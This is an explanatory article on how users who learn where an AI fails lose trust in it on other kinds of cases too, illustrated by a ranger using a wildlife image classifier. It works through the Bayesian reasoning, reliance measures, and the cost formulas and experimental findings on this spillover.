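# Loss of trust in an AI everywhere after users learn where it fails

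## What does it mean to lose trust in an AI everywhere?

Global trust loss occurs when a person learns that an AI fails on one kind of case and then trusts it less, or uses it less, on other kinds too. Suppose a ranger sorts wildlife camera photographs with an image classifier, a program that identifies what a picture shows. The ranger learns that the classifier often gets night photographs wrong and sensibly stops using it on them. But the ranger also stops using it on daylight photographs, where it identifies animals more accurately than the ranger can.

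Researchers have studied people's trust in machines for decades, at first with autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers and more recently with AI systems that give advice. Trusting a machine too much or too little can do damage. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of earlier work, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Telling people where a system fails should prevent accidents like the ship's. Experiments have had mixed results on whether it also leads people to refuse the system's help on work that it does well.

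### Failure regions, trust and reliance

The night photographs are a failure region, a describable set of cases on which an AI is markedly less accurate than elsewhere. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates systematic errors, which people can learn to recognize, from random errors, which follow no pattern. If all of an AI's errors were random, a user could only compare the AI's average accuracy with their own, and would do best to follow the AI always if it were more accurate and never if it were less. Because a failure region can be described, a user can follow the AI on some kinds of case and not on others.

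Teaching means telling or showing users where an AI errs before they use it, through examples, rules or descriptions of its behavior. In an experiment in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with an AI's help. The training materials gave the AI's accuracy as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights, 86% on images with none and 62% on images with one to four. During training, people also saw sets of example images from such groups after they had answered. To use this knowledge later, a person has to judge which group an image belongs to by estimating how many lights it contains, even though it is too blurred to show them clearly.

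Trust is a user's belief or attitude about how well the AI will do. Researchers measure it with ratings, estimates or bets. Reliance is what the user does: accepting the AI's answer, or delegating the case to it. Lee and See place trust between a person's beliefs about a machine and the intention to use it, and they list many other factors that affect whether the person then uses it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People who are confident in their own skill also tend to do the work themselves. Reliance can also occur without trust. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, someone distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option.

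Underreliance means failing to use the AI's answer when using it would have given a better result. The ranger who ignores a correct daylight answer and gets the animal wrong is underrelying. Overreliance means using the AI's answer when the user would have done better without it. The older literature on automation calls underreliance disuse and overreliance misuse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) applies the terms to single pieces of advice, so a user underrelies by rejecting correct advice and overrelies by accepting incorrect advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts it as overreliance when users hand over a task they should have kept.

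In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, 80 are taken by day, outside the failure region, and the classifier is right on 90% of them. The other 20 are taken at night, inside the failure region, and the classifier is right on 40% of them. The ranger working alone is right on 70% of each group, and so is more accurate than the classifier only at night.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

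Lee and See use the terms calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well a person's trust fits a machine. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) applies the same terms to AI tools for programmers.

Calibration is how closely trust matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. If the classifier's accuracy dropped from 90% to 40% but the ranger's estimate of it fell only from 75% to 70%, the ranger's trust would have poor resolution.

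Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part or aspect of a machine. Lee and See call it functional when trust differs between functions and modes, and temporal when trust changes over time or with the situation. Going from day to night changes the situation, so it falls under temporal specificity, although a designer could equally describe night recognition as a separate function. The choice matters little here, so specificity can be taken broadly as how far a user's trust differs between parts, functions or kinds of case.

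A person can be well calibrated on average but have no specificity. The classifier is right on 80 of the 100 photographs (72 by day and 8 by night), so a ranger who expects it to be right 80% of the time on any photograph matches its average exactly. But that ranger underestimates its daytime accuracy, which is 90%, and expects twice its true nighttime accuracy of 40%. Global trust loss counts as a failure of specificity because a ranger who learns of the night failures has only this one estimate to revise, and lowering it makes the daytime error worse.

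Few people are likely to be so extreme, and the loss can spread in part. Spillover is the fall in reliance outside the failure region, and the spillover ratio is that fall divided by the fall inside the region. If the ranger used to accept 80% of the classifier's answers on both day and night photographs, and now accepts 60% by day and 30% by night, reliance has fallen by 20 points outside the region and 50 points inside it, a ratio of 0.4. The ratio is 0 if reliance fell only inside the region, and 1 if it fell equally inside and outside.

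Spillover may also last. Lee and See point out that people learn what a machine can do largely by relying on it and watching the result, so trust in a machine is unlikely to recover if nobody uses it. A ranger who has stopped using the classifier for daylight photographs no longer sees it label them correctly.

### How researchers can detect it

To detect global trust loss, an experimenter has to measure reliance separately inside and outside the failure region. The experimenter also needs a baseline, either a measurement from before the person learned of the failures or a control group that never learned of them. Without a baseline, the experimenter can't tell whether learning of the failures caused the underreliance. The ranger, for example, might have been ignoring good daylight advice out of pride or habit even before learning that the AI fails at night.

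It is better to measure reliance before and after users see the AI's mistakes and to compare the change with a control group's, because reliance also drifts for other reasons, such as practice, fatigue or familiarity with the AI. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) gave 234 people two batches of hotel reviews to sort into genuine and fake, with help from an AI that was right on eight of every ten. Between the batches, most participants did an exercise that exposed some of the AI's mistakes, while a control group handled the same items as ordinary tasks. After the exercise, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. This drop is weak evidence that the exercise reduced reliance, because the change between batches did not differ significantly across the groups, controls included. The study also did not separate the kinds of reviews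 on which the AI was strong from those on which it was weak, so even a clear drop would not have shown where reliance had fallen.

The measured loss of trust also depends on when it is measured. Lee and See describe an analysis of operators' trust over time in which a fault had most of its effect immediately, and the effect then decayed exponentially. A test right after users learn where an AI fails may therefore show a larger drop in trust than a test a week later.

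Many studies take a shortcut and ask users how much they trust the system overall. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) observes that much empirical work still treats trust as one global self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability. For spillover the shortcut fails as a matter of arithmetic. Let the ranger begin by expecting the classifier to be right on 80% of photographs of either kind, and let the overall estimate then fall to 70%. Very different changes of mind lead to that same figure:

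| What happened to the ranger's trust | Expected accuracy by day | Expected accuracy by night | Overall estimate | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fell only for night photographs | 80% | 30% | 70% | 0 |
| It fell mostly for night photographs | 75% | 50% | 70% | 0.17 |
| It fell equally for both | 70% | 70% | 70% | 1 |

The table assumes that the ranger weights the two kinds of photograph by how common they are. The ranger may not do this when giving a rating on a scale from "distrust" to "trust". Lee and See report that a machine's worst behavior tends to shape people's trust in it. If so, the 20 night photographs could lower the rating by far more than their share.

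Ratings also predict behavior only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about their willingness to rely on an AI followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. The score therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. A rating could drop with little change in reliance, or stay the same while reliance changed a lot.

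### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Counting how often people agree with an AI does not show whether they rely on it either, because a person may have reached the same correct answer alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each person answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. They exclude cases where the advice matches the person's first answer, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. In a review of 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, Raees and Papangelis found that 20 used a step-by-step procedure.

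From the cases that remain, Schemmer and colleagues compute two rates. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice:

RAIR = (person starts wrong, AI is right, person ends right) ÷ (person starts wrong, AI is right)

Suppose the ranger first names the wrong animal in 20 photographs that the classifier labels correctly. The ranger then changes to the classifier's answer on 12 of them, so RAIR is 12/20, or 0.6. The other 8 are cases of underreliance.

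Relative self-reliance, or RSR, is how often people who start out right resist wrong advice:

RSR = (person starts right, AI is wrong, person ends right) ÷ (person starts right, AI is wrong)

If the ranger is right at first and the classifier is wrong on 10 more photographs, and the ranger keeps the original answer on 7 of them, RSR is 7/10, or 0.7. The other 3 are cases of overreliance.

A user who rejects everything the AI offers scores a perfect 1 on RSR and 0 on RAIR, so someone who looked only at RSR could mistake a total loss of trust for good judgment. The two rates also use different photographs. If the ranger's mistakes and the classifier's are independent, the ranger starts wrong and the classifier is right on about 24 of the 100 photographs, and roughly 22 of those were taken in daylight (80 × 0.3 × 0.9). The ranger starts right and the classifier is wrong on about 14, and roughly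 8 of those were taken at night (20 × 0.7 × 0.6). Spillover should therefore appear mainly as a drop in RAIR, but an experimenter still has to compute the rates for day and night separately to distinguish it from a drop inside the failure region.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the rest also saw highlights of the words that had influenced it. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), while RSR hardly differed. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without the highlights and 4.40 with them, so measuring trust alone would have suggested that the highlights made no difference. The participants without highlights had heard nothing about any failure region, yet they still rejected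 about 70% of the advice that would have corrected them.

### An early finding on the spread of distrust

Well before AI advisers were common, researchers were studying how far distrust spreads. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated industrial plant and could leave control to the automation or take over by hand. Any sign of incompetence lowered the operators' trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. Operators' use of the automation closely tracked their trust in it, and they took manual control when they distrusted it.

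Lee and See drew on this work, and on a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, when they wrote that a fault did not lower trust in similar but functionally independent controllers. The finding that distrust spread within a component is more relevant to the ranger, because one classifier handles both day and night photographs. If people treat the classifier as Muir and Moray's operators treated a single component, distrust of its results at night should spread to its results by day.

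It is unclear how far the 1996 experiments can be relied on. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates running a simulated pasteurizer but did not reproduce another of the 1996 findings, that operators' trust rests first on faith and only later on the machine's record. Distrust has not reliably stayed confined to the faulty component either. Later studies often found that one faulty aid lowered trust in the sound ones beside it, as Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) recount in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*.

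## How far should reliance fall, and when does the fall cancel the benefit of teaching?

A ranger who sees the classifier fail at night may be reasonable to trust it less by day too. If the ranger doesn't know how accurate the classifier is, its failures at night can be a sign that it is less accurate overall than expected. The lost trust may still do harm, and the amount depends on how much less the ranger uses the classifier by day and how much more accurate it is than the ranger in daylight.

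### Failures as evidence about the whole system

Suppose the ranger assumes the classifier is either strong or weak. A strong classifier is right on 90% of daylight photographs and 40% of night ones, and a weak one is right on 60% and 20%. Before seeing any results, the ranger thinks there is a 70% chance that the classifier is strong, so its expected accuracy on daylight photographs is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60%, or 81%.

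The ranger now sees it get a night photograph wrong. A strong classifier does this 60% of the time and a weak one 80% of the time, so the failure points slightly towards a weak one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the classifier is strong:

(0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.42 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.64

Expected accuracy by day falls to about 79%, although the ranger has seen none of the classifier's daylight work. Further failures lower it more:

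| Night failures in a row | Probability that the classifier is strong | Expected accuracy by day | Expected accuracy by night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 81% | 34% |
| 1 | 64% | 79% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | 36% | 71% | 27% |
| 6 | 29% | 69% | 26% |

After five failures in a row, the classifier's expected daytime accuracy is barely above the ranger's 70%. After a sixth, it is below 70%, and a ranger who wants as many correct labels as possible should stop using the classifier altogether.

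The first five failures give the ranger good reason to lower the estimate of the classifier's daytime accuracy by 10 points, but no reason to use it less by day, because it is still the better choice. Real users seldom wait until an AI stops being the better choice and then switch all at once. In an experiment reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), people became steadily more likely to hand a question to an AI as their estimate of its accuracy rose. A ranger who behaves this way will use the classifier less by day after each failure and lose accuracy as a result, even if every estimate is sound.

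After five failures, the estimates in the table also fall further by day (10 points) than by night (7 points), a spillover ratio of 1.5 for trust. The two kinds of classifier differ more by day than by night, so learning which kind is in use changes the daytime estimate more. A high spillover ratio in people's trust therefore doesn't by itself show that they reasoned badly.

Night failures are weak evidence against a classifier because even a strong one gets most night photographs wrong. A daylight failure is four times as likely from a weak classifier as from a strong one, and a single one would lower the estimate of daytime accuracy from 81% to 71%, about as much as five night failures would. A correct answer at night is twice as likely from a strong classifier as from a weak one, so it more than offsets two night failures.

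### When losing trust elsewhere is a mistake

The ranger doubts the classifier on daylight photographs only because the ranger doesn't know which kind it is. If a reliable tester reports that it is right on 90% of daylight photographs, the ranger can rule out the weak kind, and then even many night failures are no reason to trust it less by day. Teaching often supplies this kind of information, as the accuracy figures in the traffic-light experiment did. A learner who believed those figures would be wrong to lose trust in the AI on the groups of images where it did well, though one who doubted them, perhaps because the tester had used different images, could reasonably lose a little.

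How the ranger came to see the failures matters as well. A teacher may pick five night photographs because the classifier got them wrong. The teacher could find five such photographs for a strong classifier as easily as for a weak one, so they are almost no evidence of whether this classifier is strong or weak. If the ranger treats them like five failures that turned up by chance, the daytime estimate will wrongly drop from 81% to 71%.

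Bad results at night also have to be worse than the ranger expected to justify less trust by day. The ranger in the example first expects 34% accuracy at night, so a report that the true figure is 40% is better than expected, even though 40% is a serious weakness. Because the example allows only two possibilities, the ranger can then be certain that the classifier is strong, and the daytime estimate rises to 90%. A ranger who had expected 80% at night would have reason to lower the daytime estimate.

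One good reason to use the classifier less outside the failure region, even when its accuracy there is known, is that the ranger may be unable to tell which photographs are outside. If a photograph taken at dusk has probability q of belonging to the failure region, the classifier's expected accuracy on it is (90 − 50q)%, which is below the ranger's 70% once q exceeds 0.4. If half of dusk photographs belong to the region and the ranger can't tell which, the ranger should label all of them without the classifier, including the half on which it would have done well. An experimenter who knows which photographs belong to the region would record the reduced use on that half as spillover.

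### How closely accuracy in one region tracks accuracy in another

With more than two possibilities, it is easier to describe the same reasoning as a correlation. Suppose that across all the classifiers the ranger might be facing, accuracy by day and accuracy by night have a correlation of ρ, and that the ranger's uncertainty about each (its standard deviation) is σ_day and σ_night. If uncertainty follows the usual bell-shaped distribution, the daytime estimate should fall by

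ρ × (σ_day ÷ σ_night) × (shortfall at night)

Suppose the ranger expects 80% accuracy on both day and night photographs, is equally unsure about both, and then learns that accuracy at night is 40%, a shortfall of 40 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the daytime estimate should fall by 20 points to 60%, and the ranger should stop using the classifier entirely. With a correlation of 0.2, it should fall by only 8 points to 72%, and the ranger should keep using the classifier by day. The dividing line is a correlation of 0.25. If the ranger already has a reliable figure for daytime accuracy, σ_day is zero and the daytime estimate should not fall.

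Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, built this idea into a model of how people's trust in a robot moves from one task to another. Earlier models gave a person one trust score for the whole robot. In this model every task has its own hidden score, and a curve converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 that the robot will succeed. The scores form a Gaussian process, meaning that those for any set of tasks follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. A function called the kernel sets how strongly two tasks are related:

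k(x, x′) = exp(−distance²)

The distance is measured in a "psychological task space" in which similar tasks lie close together. When the person first sees the robot succeed or fail, Bayes' rule moves the hidden score for the observed task and moves the score for any other task k times as far, so k is the spillover ratio on the hidden scale. It is 1 for identical tasks, 0.37 for tasks a distance of 1 apart, and 0.02 at a distance of 2. Because k never reaches zero, a failure at one task in the basic model lowers trust in the robot at every other task, at least slightly.

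Soh and colleagues asked 32 people to rate on a seven-point scale how far they trusted a household robot to do particular tasks, such as picking up a glass cup or moving to a door. The participants then watched the robot succeed twice or fail twice, and rated it again. They also did this with a simulated self-driving car. Ratings changed more for tasks in the same category as the ones they had watched than for tasks in another category, but the average change for the other category was still above zero. The evidence for that smaller change is weak because the study measured the size of each change regardless of its direction, so people who merely wavered between their first and second ratings would also have produced an average above zero.

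The task-by-task models predicted new participants' ratings better than a model with one trust score, though not by a wide margin. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best version's average error was 0.158 for the household robot and 0.172 for the car, compared with 0.182 and 0.208 for the single-score model. The best version added a neural network to correct the Bayesian update. The correction was often large, so Soh and colleagues concluded that trust is not purely Bayesian.

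A model of this sort describes how far people carry trust from one task to another, which may differ from how far they should. People go by how similar two tasks seem, which can mislead them. The robot model based the distances between tasks on the wording of their descriptions, so it predicted a trust of 0.83 in the robot's ability to "Navigate to the moon". Judging how far trust should carry is harder with AI systems because they can accomplish very complex tasks and fail seemingly trivial ones (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024, *Human Learning about AI Performance*).

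However, a model's performance on different tasks is correlated to some degree. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compared the scores of leading AI models on a range of economic benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Someone who doesn't know how good a model is can therefore learn something about its general level from one poor result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found that one number per model predicts benchmark scores well, but it also found some specialized models, including ones strong at coding and poor at vision and mathematics. Both analyses compare models' average scores, which cover much more than a single failure region. If nearly every classifier struggles with night photographs, a ranger who sees this one struggle with them has learned little about how it compares with the rest.

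People may also assume that an AI's abilities in different subjects are more closely correlated than they are. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how well another person or an AI had done on the same questions. Two-thirds of participants saw the true scores after each set. Even they treated the AI's abilities in the four subjects as much more closely correlated than another person's, although the real correlations were similar for people and AIs. If their assumptions about other people were roughly right, then seeing the AI do poorly in one subject would make them trust it too little in the subjects it was good at. The participants did distinguish between subjects to some extent, so they did not trust the AI equally in all of them.

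### Comparing people with the Bayesian benchmark

Researchers can't easily say how much carry-over of trust between tasks is irrational without knowing how closely users should expect the AI's accuracy in those tasks to be related. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 people used the same simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. People who ended one task with a belief in the AI 10 points higher began the next with an expectation 3 to 4 points higher. The experimenters treated any carry-over as irrational because they considered the tasks unrelated. That benchmark is too strict for users who don't know how good the AI is, since a good result in one task makes a strong AI more likely, and a strong AI would tend to do better in the next task too. The experimenters had fixed the AI's accuracy separately for each task (30%, 60% and 90%), but participants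 didn't know this, so a carry-over of 3 or 4 points in 10 could be too much or too little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) makes a similar point about AI recommendations in general: when people don't know how an AI arrives at its advice, the right Bayesian answer isn't obvious.

The benchmark is more reliable within a single task, because each answer bears directly on the accuracy that people are estimating. Biswas and colleagues found that people in this setting revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the time, people's stated estimates did not change after they saw whether the AI was right. When the estimates did change, they moved about 95% as far as the benchmark required. The 95% figure doesn't show that people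 are near-perfect learners, because it excludes every case in which they should have changed their estimate and didn't. People may also have rounded away small changes of mind and reported the same estimate. A modest average loss of trust from spillover could therefore come from a few people losing a lot while most report no change.

### What the lost reliance costs

Whether or not the ranger's doubts are reasonable, using the classifier less by day has a cost that can be set against the benefit of using it less at night. Let r_out be the share of daylight photographs that the ranger leaves to the classifier, and r_in the share of night photographs. The ranger is right on 70% of the photographs kept back. Handing over a daylight photograph raises the chance of a correct label by 20 points, and handing over a night photograph lowers it by 30. Since 80% of photographs come from daytime, the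 accuracy of ranger and classifier together is

team accuracy = 0.70 + (0.8 × 0.20) r_out − (0.2 × 0.30) r_in = 0.70 + 0.16 r_out − 0.06 r_in

A ranger who hands over every daylight photograph and no night ones reaches 86%, against 80% for the classifier alone.

Now suppose the ranger at first leaves 90% of all photographs to the classifier, for a team accuracy of 79.0%. Teaching then cuts reliance at night to 30%. If nothing else changed, accuracy would rise to 82.6%. But reliance by day also falls, from 90% to 65%, and accuracy ends up at 78.6%. Accuracy is then slightly lower than before teaching, even though what the ranger learned was true and useful, and the ranger reduced reliance mostly at night, where the lesson applies.

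The general rule follows from comparing the two effects. Let p be the failure region's share of cases, d the AI's deficit inside it compared with the person, and a its advantage outside. Teaching gains p·d for each point by which reliance falls inside the region, and loses (1−p)·a for each point by which it falls outside. It therefore pays only if

spillover ratio < p·d ÷ ((1−p)·a)

For the ranger the right-hand side is 0.06 ÷ 0.16, or 0.375. In the near cancellation just described, reliance fell by 25 points by day and 60 at night, a ratio of 0.42, which is just over the limit. The limit depends heavily on the case:

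| Situation | p | d | a | Highest spillover ratio at which teaching pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ranger's classifier | 20% | 30 points | 20 points | 0.375 |
| Night photographs are rare | 5% | 30 points | 20 points | 0.08 |
| Night photographs are half of the total | 50% | 30 points | 20 points | 1.5 |
| The classifier is only slightly worse at night (60% right) | 20% | 10 points | 20 points | 0.125 |
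| The classifier is almost useless at night (10% right) | 20% | 60 points | 20 points | 0.75 |
| The classifier is only slightly better by day (75% right) | 20% | 30 points | 5 points | 1.5 |

The fall in reliance elsewhere that cancels the benefit of teaching is smallest for AI systems that fail rarely and do much better than people the rest of the time. If night photographs make up 5% of the total, a 60-point fall in reliance at night adds only 0.9 points of accuracy, and a five-point fall by day is enough to cancel that gain. An experiment with a typical number of participants could easily miss a five-point fall, so a result of "no significant spillover" is poor evidence that teaching people about a rare failure did more good than harm.

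If the limit is above 1, accuracy improves even when reliance falls equally inside and outside the region. This happens exactly when p·d exceeds (1−p)·a, which means the AI is less accurate than the person on average. A person who could not tell the regions apart would then do best to ignore the AI completely.

The benefit of teaching also depends on how much users already relied on the AI inside the region, because reliance there can't fall below zero. If the ranger already distrusted the classifier at night and used it on only 20% of night photographs, teaching could add at most 1.2 points of accuracy. A 7.5-point fall in daytime reliance would cancel that gain.

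### When caution everywhere is worth its price

The calculation so far counts every mistake equally. If a mistake on a night photograph does three times as much harm as one on a day photograph, perhaps because the night photographs are the ones that show poachers, the limit triples to 1.125. The ranger would then gain from a general loss of trust, even though it means more mislabeled photographs overall.

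A mistake made by following an AI can also do more harm than one the person would have made without it. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer relies on training, supervisors and colleagues instead, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. Suppose that following a wrong answer from the classifier does 1.5 times as much harm as the ranger's own mistake. The classifier's advantage by day then shrinks from 20 points to 15, its deficit at night doubles from 30 to 60, and the limit rises to exactly 1. At three times the harm, the classifier has no advantage even by day, so the ranger loses nothing by giving it up.

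This argument for caution assumes that people judge well without the AI. The chatbot paper holds that when a health worker rejects a correct answer, the system has at worst failed to add value. But if the person alone is wrong 30% of the time and the AI 10%, every hundred cases the person decides instead of the AI will produce 20 extra mistakes, some of them serious. Caution everywhere makes sense only if the AI's mistakes, though fewer, do more harm in total than the person's.

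Effort, by contrast, lowers the limit on spillover. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who either accepts an AI's answer or solves the problem alone, which takes time or mental effort. Counting that effort lowers the AI accuracy at which accepting becomes worthwhile. If the effort of solving a case alone is as bad for the ranger as losing 5 points of accuracy, the classifier's advantage by day rises to 25 points and its deficit at night falls to 25. The limit then drops from 0.375 to 0.25, so less spillover is enough to cancel the benefit of teaching. The same effort can lead a person to accept AI answers that are less accurate than their own, which is why the paper treats it as a cause of overreliance.

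### When users can sort good answers from bad

The formula for team accuracy assumes that within each group, such as the daytime photographs, the ones the ranger leaves to the classifier are no easier or harder, for either of them, than the ones the ranger keeps. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show how much accuracy can vary when this kind of assumption fails. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the opposite. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the person accepts 70% of its answers, final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which answers the person accepts. A person who can't tell right answers from wrong ones should expect 58%, which is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3.

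People who do sort may lose little through spillover, or even gain. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models workers who defer to the AI first on the cases where they are least likely to be right themselves. As their reliance increases, accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, so a worker past the peak would benefit from relying on the AI less. The ranger can benefit in the same way. Suppose that half the daylight photographs are clear and half are unclear. The ranger labels 95% of the clear ones and 45% of the unclear ones correctly, while the classifier is right on 90% of both. If daylight reliance falls from 90% to 65%, and the whole fall is on clear photographs, it adds one percentage point to team accuracy, whereas the formula predicts a loss of four. Team accuracy after teaching would be 83.6% instead of 78.6%. The formula is therefore a fair guide when users withdraw from an AI indiscriminately,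 but too pessimistic when they withdraw first from the cases they can handle best.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two ways of losing accuracy. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible choice between the two answers on every case. The distance between them has two parts:

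- Reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the AI as often as the person does.
- Discrimination loss is the rest. It comes from following the AI on the wrong cases, given how often the person follows it.

Guo and colleagues express both as fractions of the ideal decision-maker's improvement over the AI alone or the person alone, whichever is better, but percentage points are easier to follow here. A simplified version for the ranger counts reliance over all photographs and assumes an ideal ranger who knows only whether each photograph was taken by day or at night. That ideal ranger uses the classifier on all the daylight photographs, which are 80% of the total, and reaches 86% accuracy.

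| | Before teaching | After teaching with spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all photographs left to the classifier | 90% | 58% |
| Best accuracy possible at that level of reliance | 83.0% | 81.6% |
| Actual accuracy | 79.0% | 78.6% |
| Reliance loss | 3.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Discrimination loss | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |

Actual accuracy hardly changes, but the reasons for the shortfall do. Before teaching, the ranger used the classifier slightly too much and did not distinguish between day and night. Afterwards the ranger distinguished between them better but used the classifier far too little. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the teaching had done nothing, and might try to explain the failure region more clearly. Judging by the table, reassuring the ranger about daylight photographs would probably help more, since restoring daylight reliance to 90%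 would add four points to accuracy.

Real experiments don't always have this balance. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants relied on the AI more than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall from the ideal came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. When a person and an AI are about equally accurate overall, changing how often the person follows the AI makes little difference unless the person also gets better at choosing when to follow it. A general loss of trust would therefore have done little harm in this experiment. In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that always following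 it would have beaten their results in every condition. A general loss of trust would have done substantial harm in that case, and getting better at choosing when to follow the AI would have helped little.

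## Do errors on one kind of task lower reliance on other kinds?

When an AI makes errors on one kind of task, people often trust it less on another kind, and sometimes use it less too. The effect is usually moderate, and in one experiment people instead handed more of a hard task to an AI that made mistakes on an easy one.

In the best-known study of how people react to a machine's errors, *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it and rely on less accurate human forecasts. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) describes many later studies that found the same pattern in other settings. But the 2015 experiments measured whether people avoided the algorithm as a whole and didn't confine its errors to one kind of task, so they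 can't show whether distrust spreads from one kind of task to others.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, came closer by giving the errors a pattern. They showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

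Someone who expected the tool to perform as well as it had before, and who cared only about average earnings, should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. People bid less than that, but they lowered their bids by only 6 cents as the tool's record worsened, when a 20-cent drop was justified. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the tool's instructions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their own skill. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference too small for the study to distinguish from zero. These averages combine bids on simple and complex new diagrams, so people may have cut their bids only for diagrams like the ones the tool had failed on.

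### Bets on mathematics and trivia

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured trust separately for two kinds of question. Their participants played a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the system's answer and its confidence score, such as 91%. They judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgment, and then found out whether they were correct. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

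In normal operation, the system was right 70% of the time, and its confidence score was generally higher when it was right (45% to 85%) than when it was wrong (20% to 55%). The experimenters then inserted wrong answers with confidence scores of 70% to 100%.

They first tested how such errors affected trust when the errors weren't confined to one kind of question. One group of 30 people saw ten normal answers, then five confidently wrong ones, then 45 more normal ones, while a control group of 39 saw only normal answers. The first group bet 5 cents on average, and the control group bet 7 cents. After the errors, the first group earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group. Another group saw five correct answers with misleadingly low scores, and later earned 4.2 cents per question. This group saw no extra mistakes, so much of the damage seems to come from learning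 that the score can mislead.

Further groups saw one, three, seven or nine confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% |
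| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

Bets hardly recovered in any group. People's judgments recovered better, at least after five or more errors. Late in the game, those who had seen five errors could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the control group, but they still bet 1.5 cents less.

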